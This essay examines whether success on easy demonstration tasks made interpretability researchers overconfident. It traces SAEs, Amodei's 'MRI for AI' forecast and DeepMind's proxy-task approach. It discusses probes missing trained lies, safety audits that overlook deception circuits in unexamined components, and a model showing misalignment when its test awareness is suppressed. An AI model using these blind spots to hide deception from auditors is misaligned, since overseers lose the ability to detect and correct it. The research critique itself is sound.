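The tools that failed to explain Gemma's mistake had all done well on models with planted flaws, so anyone who had judged them only on those models would have expected too much of them. Critics suspect that the whole field made the same kind of error with its demonstration tasks. To support this, they would need to show what people believed at the time, that the evidence didn't justify it, and that success on easy tasks led people to believe it.

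An annual poll of researchers would be the best evidence, but none seems to exist. The available evidence is mostly essays, interviews and forum posts by a few prominent people, who may have been more hopeful than their colleagues or just more willing to say so.

### From modest hopes to an "MRI for AI"

The hopes researchers put in writing were often modest. In 2022 the IOI team wanted evidence that explaining large language models wasn't hopeless. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate from late 2023, a defender of the field argued that similar results showed models weren't a complete mess inside, as they could have been. The defender's main examples were induction heads and a neuron that responds to French text.

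The sceptics in the debate questioned even these examples. They argued that the neuron might do something nobody can explain, but only when the text is in French. They also estimated that replacing an induction head with code that strictly continues repeated patterns would recover only 10–20% of what the head contributes to the model's predictions.

The sceptics also doubted that any explanation would be complete enough to matter. By their rough calculation, an explanation that captures less than 98% of GPT-4's performance describes a model no better than GPT-3.5, so it could leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more dangerous. The defender found this compelling, though the important differences between the models might lie in only a few places. The defender's hope was based on easy tasks, but the defender was far from certain and agreed that the methods weren't yet useful for anything outside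 interpretability.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raised expectations because they looked like a possible way to decipher perfectly what a model is thinking about. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a 2025 conversation with Joshua Clymer, Neel Nanda recalled that about a year earlier he had thought SAEs had a decent chance of being "a really big deal". Nanda answered "Basically" when Clymer asked him whether his team had now given up on them.

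The boldest forecast came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He felt that researchers were "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He would bet strongly that within five to ten years they could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he compared to giving a patient an MRI scan. He also announced that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

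The goal was more ambitious than the bet, which allowed time until at least 2030. Companies sometimes set goals they expect to miss, so the bet is probably a better guide to what Amodei believed. The table lists the main results he cited, along with limitations that he or Anthropic's researchers had already disclosed.

| Result | Known limit |
|---|---|
| 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet | Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts |
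| A circuit that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin | The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried |
| Claude plans its rhymes | Researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems |
| Teams found a flaw planted in a model | The successful teams could also search the training data |

Amodei generalized from a few successes, which the researchers had partly selected, to most of the problems a model might have, and that step was doubtful. Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas is an easy task, with a short rule and one right answer. But he was not generalizing from GPT-2 small to the most advanced systems, because the features and rhymes came from commercial models and the last exercise tested directly for a hidden flaw.

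Amodei acknowledged that the scientific progress didn't directly show how to reduce the risks that worried him, and that people had found only a small number of circuits by hand. He also feared that extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the methods were ready. He thought the methods were too undeveloped for governments to require companies to use them yet.

Since then, Anthropic has reported wider use of interpretability but no breakthrough on this scale. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set an alignment goal for October that included using interpretability findings in assessments of Claude's behaviour. On 19 October, it reported that all its recent system cards contained these findings. It also retired the alignment goal in its current form while it considers which goals are most effective. The roadmap doesn't mention the 2027 interpretability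 goal, so we can't infer from this change whether Anthropic still expects to meet it.

Using a method in every assessment is much easier than reliably detecting most problems. In published tests, probes missed most of the lies that models had been trained to tell, and internal tools gave auditors little or no help on average. Anthropic would need a large improvement to reach its goal in 2027, and Amodei's longer-term bet has not been settled.

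### Where confidence ran ahead of the evidence

The IOI paper is a documented case of researchers claiming too much about an easy task. Its reviewers thought that a few claims were overstated or poorly supported and that the limitations section was too thin. The conference's programme chairs asked the team to justify its claims or tone them down. One reviewer objected to how the paper defined the task and to its use of the average logit difference, which lets errors on different sentences cancel out. A researcher who had helped reply to the reviewers later agreed with these criticisms.

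However, this complaint was about how well the circuit explained IOI, not whether the method would work on deception. Peer review also worked as intended, since the chairs asked for the changes before publication.

Nanda described a different case when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2022, researchers in David Bau's group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome. The edit seemed to have replaced the fact about Paris, but the model would behave the same way if the edit had left that fact in place and added a much stronger signal for Rome. Later work supported the second explanation. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome".

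Recalling a city is a typical easy task, and a correct one-word answer was consistent with both of these explanations. The difference matters to someone who wants to release a model with no knowledge of biological weapons. If the developers have only masked the knowledge without removing it, anyone with full control of the model can recover it fairly easily. Nanda still considered the original paper good work, but used it to show how easily researchers can become overconfident in one of several explanations. According to Barez and colleagues, newer editing methods have largely reduced the side effects.

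Nanda's expectations changed too. Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, he wrote that he had once seen interpretability as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He had reasoned that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. By 2025 he expected no current approach to be highly reliable against AI far more capable than people, because the tools miss things and it is very hard to prove that a model contains no deception. He also noted that most of the field's best results came from toy models or outdated language models, although he thought researchers could probably overcome that problem.

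Wiblin summarises the change in Nanda's view as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda now expects interpretability to achieve less, but thinks it more likely to achieve something useful. By that description, he had already thought a major success was unlikely, which isn't the same as being overconfident. A person can believe that a method is the only hope and still expect it to fail. In the 80,000 Hours interview transcript, Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he describes as simple, boring and effective.

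Nanda's team at Google DeepMind went further in admitting mistakes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team wrote that "it is easy to fool ourselves when doing research" and that it had made significant tactical errors in its work on SAEs. It also announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly connected with making advanced AI safe.

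It described two expectations that had failed. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar prompts, and mostly they didn't. The team would also have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract idea, such as that it is being tested. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did not beat ordinary steering vectors. The team was recalling the second expectation from memory, and people who have changed their minds may exaggerate how confident they used to be. But the first expectation led to an experiment whose result went against the team's own work.

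In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues called the assumed link between understanding and safety "largely untested". They reviewed papers rather than polling researchers, so the survey shows what people assumed in print but not how strongly they believed it. The link may still exist, and Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.

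Barez and colleagues also explain how false confidence could arise in practice. A safety team might examine 30% of a model's computations and report that it found no deception circuit, when the circuit is in the other 70%. Or the team might check the 1,000 SAE features that look most relevant to bad behaviour, when the model's deception depends on other features whose labels sound harmless. Barez and colleagues want researchers to state exactly how much they examined, for example that they found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of scores.

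A safety team often needs to show that a model doesn't have a particular mechanism, which is much harder than finding one that must exist. Demonstration tasks give researchers little practice at this. They already know that the model can copy a name or close a bracket, so some mechanism for it must exist. Dozens of successful searches for such mechanisms could make people feel that the tools are thorough without testing whether they are.

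### Warnings and early sceptics

If people were overconfident, it was despite researchers' warnings. The IOI team called its work "streetlight interpretability". Anthropic cautioned against reading much into its "deception" features, and the researchers who traced Claude's rhymes published an estimate of how often their method failed.

Sceptics also spoke up early. Dan Hendrycks says he deliberately left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities. In 2023 Casper published his criticisms, and one of the sceptics in that year's debate had dropped plans for a critical post because someone else had already written a similar one. Even these sceptics thought the field was a reasonable bet for some of the available resources.

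Outside the field, many people seem to have had too little confidence, if anything. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts wrote in August 2025 that he and his colleagues were used to reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal". Some of these critics thought it was impossible to understand neural networks in any meaningful sense. Results such as the modular addition circuit were good evidence against that view, even though they showed little about deception.

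According to Wiblin, mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, and Nanda thought it had probably become too popular relative to other work on AI alignment. This growth suggests that many people had high hopes for the field, but not that they believed the easy tasks proved much. Some may have joined because the work was interesting, or because a student could do it without a large computing budget.

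### Other reasons for high hopes

The sceptics had seen the same induction heads and circuits as everyone else but drew more cautious conclusions, so success on easy tasks can't fully explain anyone's confidence.

Hendrycks blames the prestige of leading researchers. After DeepMind announced its change of direction, he urged the community to reflect on its culture of "genius worship", particularly of Chris Olah, and said the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable. Prestige probably helped to attract people, since Olah had founded much of the field and led a team at a major company. But Hendrycks offered no way to separate the influence of Olah's prestige from that of Olah's results, which were often very good.

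DeepMind's experience with SAEs is stronger evidence for another cause, the choice of measurements. In 2024 the team compared SAEs mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of active features. New designs kept improving this score, so there was always progress to report, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for any practical purpose. The team felt it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make activations understandable, and much more once it tested them on practical tasks.

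Barez and colleagues point out that an SAE may also get a good reconstruction score without capturing how the model computes its activations. This problem has little to do with easy tasks, because the score would have been misleading on activations from any kind of text.

The appeal of elegant problems is harder to separate from the easy tasks. Google DeepMind noticed a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including its own, towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques. Modular addition appeals to researchers largely because of the properties that make it easy to interpret, such as a complete list of inputs and a rule that mathematicians already understand. Researchers drawn to elegant explanations will tend to choose tasks that have them, and may then expect such explanations elsewhere.

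Some of the disappointment may have nothing to do with overconfidence. AI advanced quickly, which left less time for a slow research programme to produce results. Models also began to write out their reasoning in English, and Nanda told Wiblin he was surprised by how much researchers could learn from reading it. Nobody could have compared studying circuits with that alternative in 2022. Reverse-engineering could have been a sensible choice when people made it and still have become less attractive within three years.

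Amodei also had reasons to sound hopeful. In his essay, he invited researchers to join Anthropic, argued for export controls that might give interpretability more time to develop, and said the company would try to gain a commercial advantage from its work. He may have been sincere, but an essay written to recruit people to a cause is weaker evidence than a private forecast of what researchers in general believed.

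The evidence partly supports the claim that easy tasks made people too confident. These tasks gave people good reason to believe that models have an understandable structure, but some people then expected the tools to do much more than anyone had tested. The best-documented mistake, DeepMind's investment in SAEs, resulted at least as much from a poor measure of progress as from the choice of tasks.

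### Would proxy tasks help?

DeepMind now wants researchers to measure progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can yet test directly. Its advice for a focused project is roughly this:

1. Choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as catching a model that secretly works against its developers.
2. Find a task on a current model that tracks progress towards this goal.
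3. Try every method that might work, starting with the simplest, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning.
4. Keep checking whether the task still tracks the goal.

Researchers should ask whether success at a proposed task would convince them that they had made progress towards the real goal, and choose another task if it wouldn't. Most demonstration tasks would fail this test. Google DeepMind doesn't recommend starting with toy models or GPT-2 small, because researchers may only find quirks that larger models don't share. Such projects can still be worthwhile, but they need a more convincing link to a safety goal.

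A good proxy may copy the difficulty of the real problem as well as its subject. For example, a future AI may produce work that people can't evaluate. Researchers could imitate this by not looking at a current model's outputs and showing them only to a weaker model.

Researchers who use a proxy task still have to argue that a method which works on it will also work on the dangerous behaviour, usually in a future model. The argument is stronger for proxy tasks because they have more in common with that behaviour. It can weaken over time, though, because a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to maximise it (Goodhart's law). DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie.

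The earlier calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose again that a method has a 30% chance of being general, meaning that it would work on the real goal. On a new proxy task, general methods succeed 70% of the time and others 10%, so success raises the probability to 75%. Researchers then spend a year adjusting their methods to this task. General methods now succeed 90% of the time, but the others succeed 60% of the time because they have learned the task's quirks. The probability after a success is now

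(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

Success rates have gone up, yet each success tells researchers much less than before.

Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from its goal, and to test their methods on different data. One reader replied that this doesn't explain how anyone would know that a proxy has stopped working. Often the only way to find out is to build a second, different proxy. Researchers learned the limits of activation-reading tools this way, when they moved from testing them on planted flaws to testing them on behaviour that nobody had planted.

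A realistic task doesn't prevent overstatement either. DeepMind's main example of good practice is Anthropic's attempt to use steering to suppress Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The DeepMind team's post says that this revealed misalignment "at a rate of roughly 8%" and that interpretability researchers had fixed a broken evaluation. But 8% was close to the highest figure in Anthropic's results, which ranged down to zero. The team mentioned in a footnote that the steering might itself have introduced misaligned behaviour, though it didn't think so. Its account was still much tidier than the results, even though the team was warning others about self-deception and the task was neither small nor easy.

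Some researchers think the new approach also discourages basic science. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Researchers who pursue only projects that could produce useful results within ten years may never attempt such work. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI even without a deep theory of intelligence.

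Induction heads give the first commenter some support. Potts credits their discovery with leading to better versions of state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Researchers studying this simple copying mechanism would have had trouble predicting that application. However, the benefit was better model performance rather than greater safety.

DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to keep doing it. It also allows for curiosity in its own projects but suggests a time limit, typically about two weeks, after which researchers should try to show that their findings help with some measurable task. They can then decide to continue if they still have promising ideas. The team believes many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas. It also expects curiosity-driven science to attract more effort than its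 value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work.

Jack Lindsey, who leads the five-person Anthropic team behind the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind considers the team unusually successful at exploratory work, partly because of its good judgement about what to study, and doubts that most researchers could safely follow the same approach.

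Another critic worries that proxy tasks will gradually replace understanding as the aim. A project that studies activations takes extra work but still has to beat simpler methods on the chosen score. Projects that reveal something true about a model without improving the score may lose support. A tool can also do well without explaining anything. For example, a natural-language autoencoder may help an auditor even though nobody can tell which part of an activation produced its description, or whether it described something that wasn't there.

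DeepMind argues that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers can use their explanation to predict something they haven't yet observed, then check whether they were right. OpenAI's researchers did this when they predicted that a small model would misplace brackets after a very long list. DeepMind considers such a prediction worth making if understanding the behaviour would also help with a safety goal. Nobody has yet shown that understanding the bracket error would help with one.
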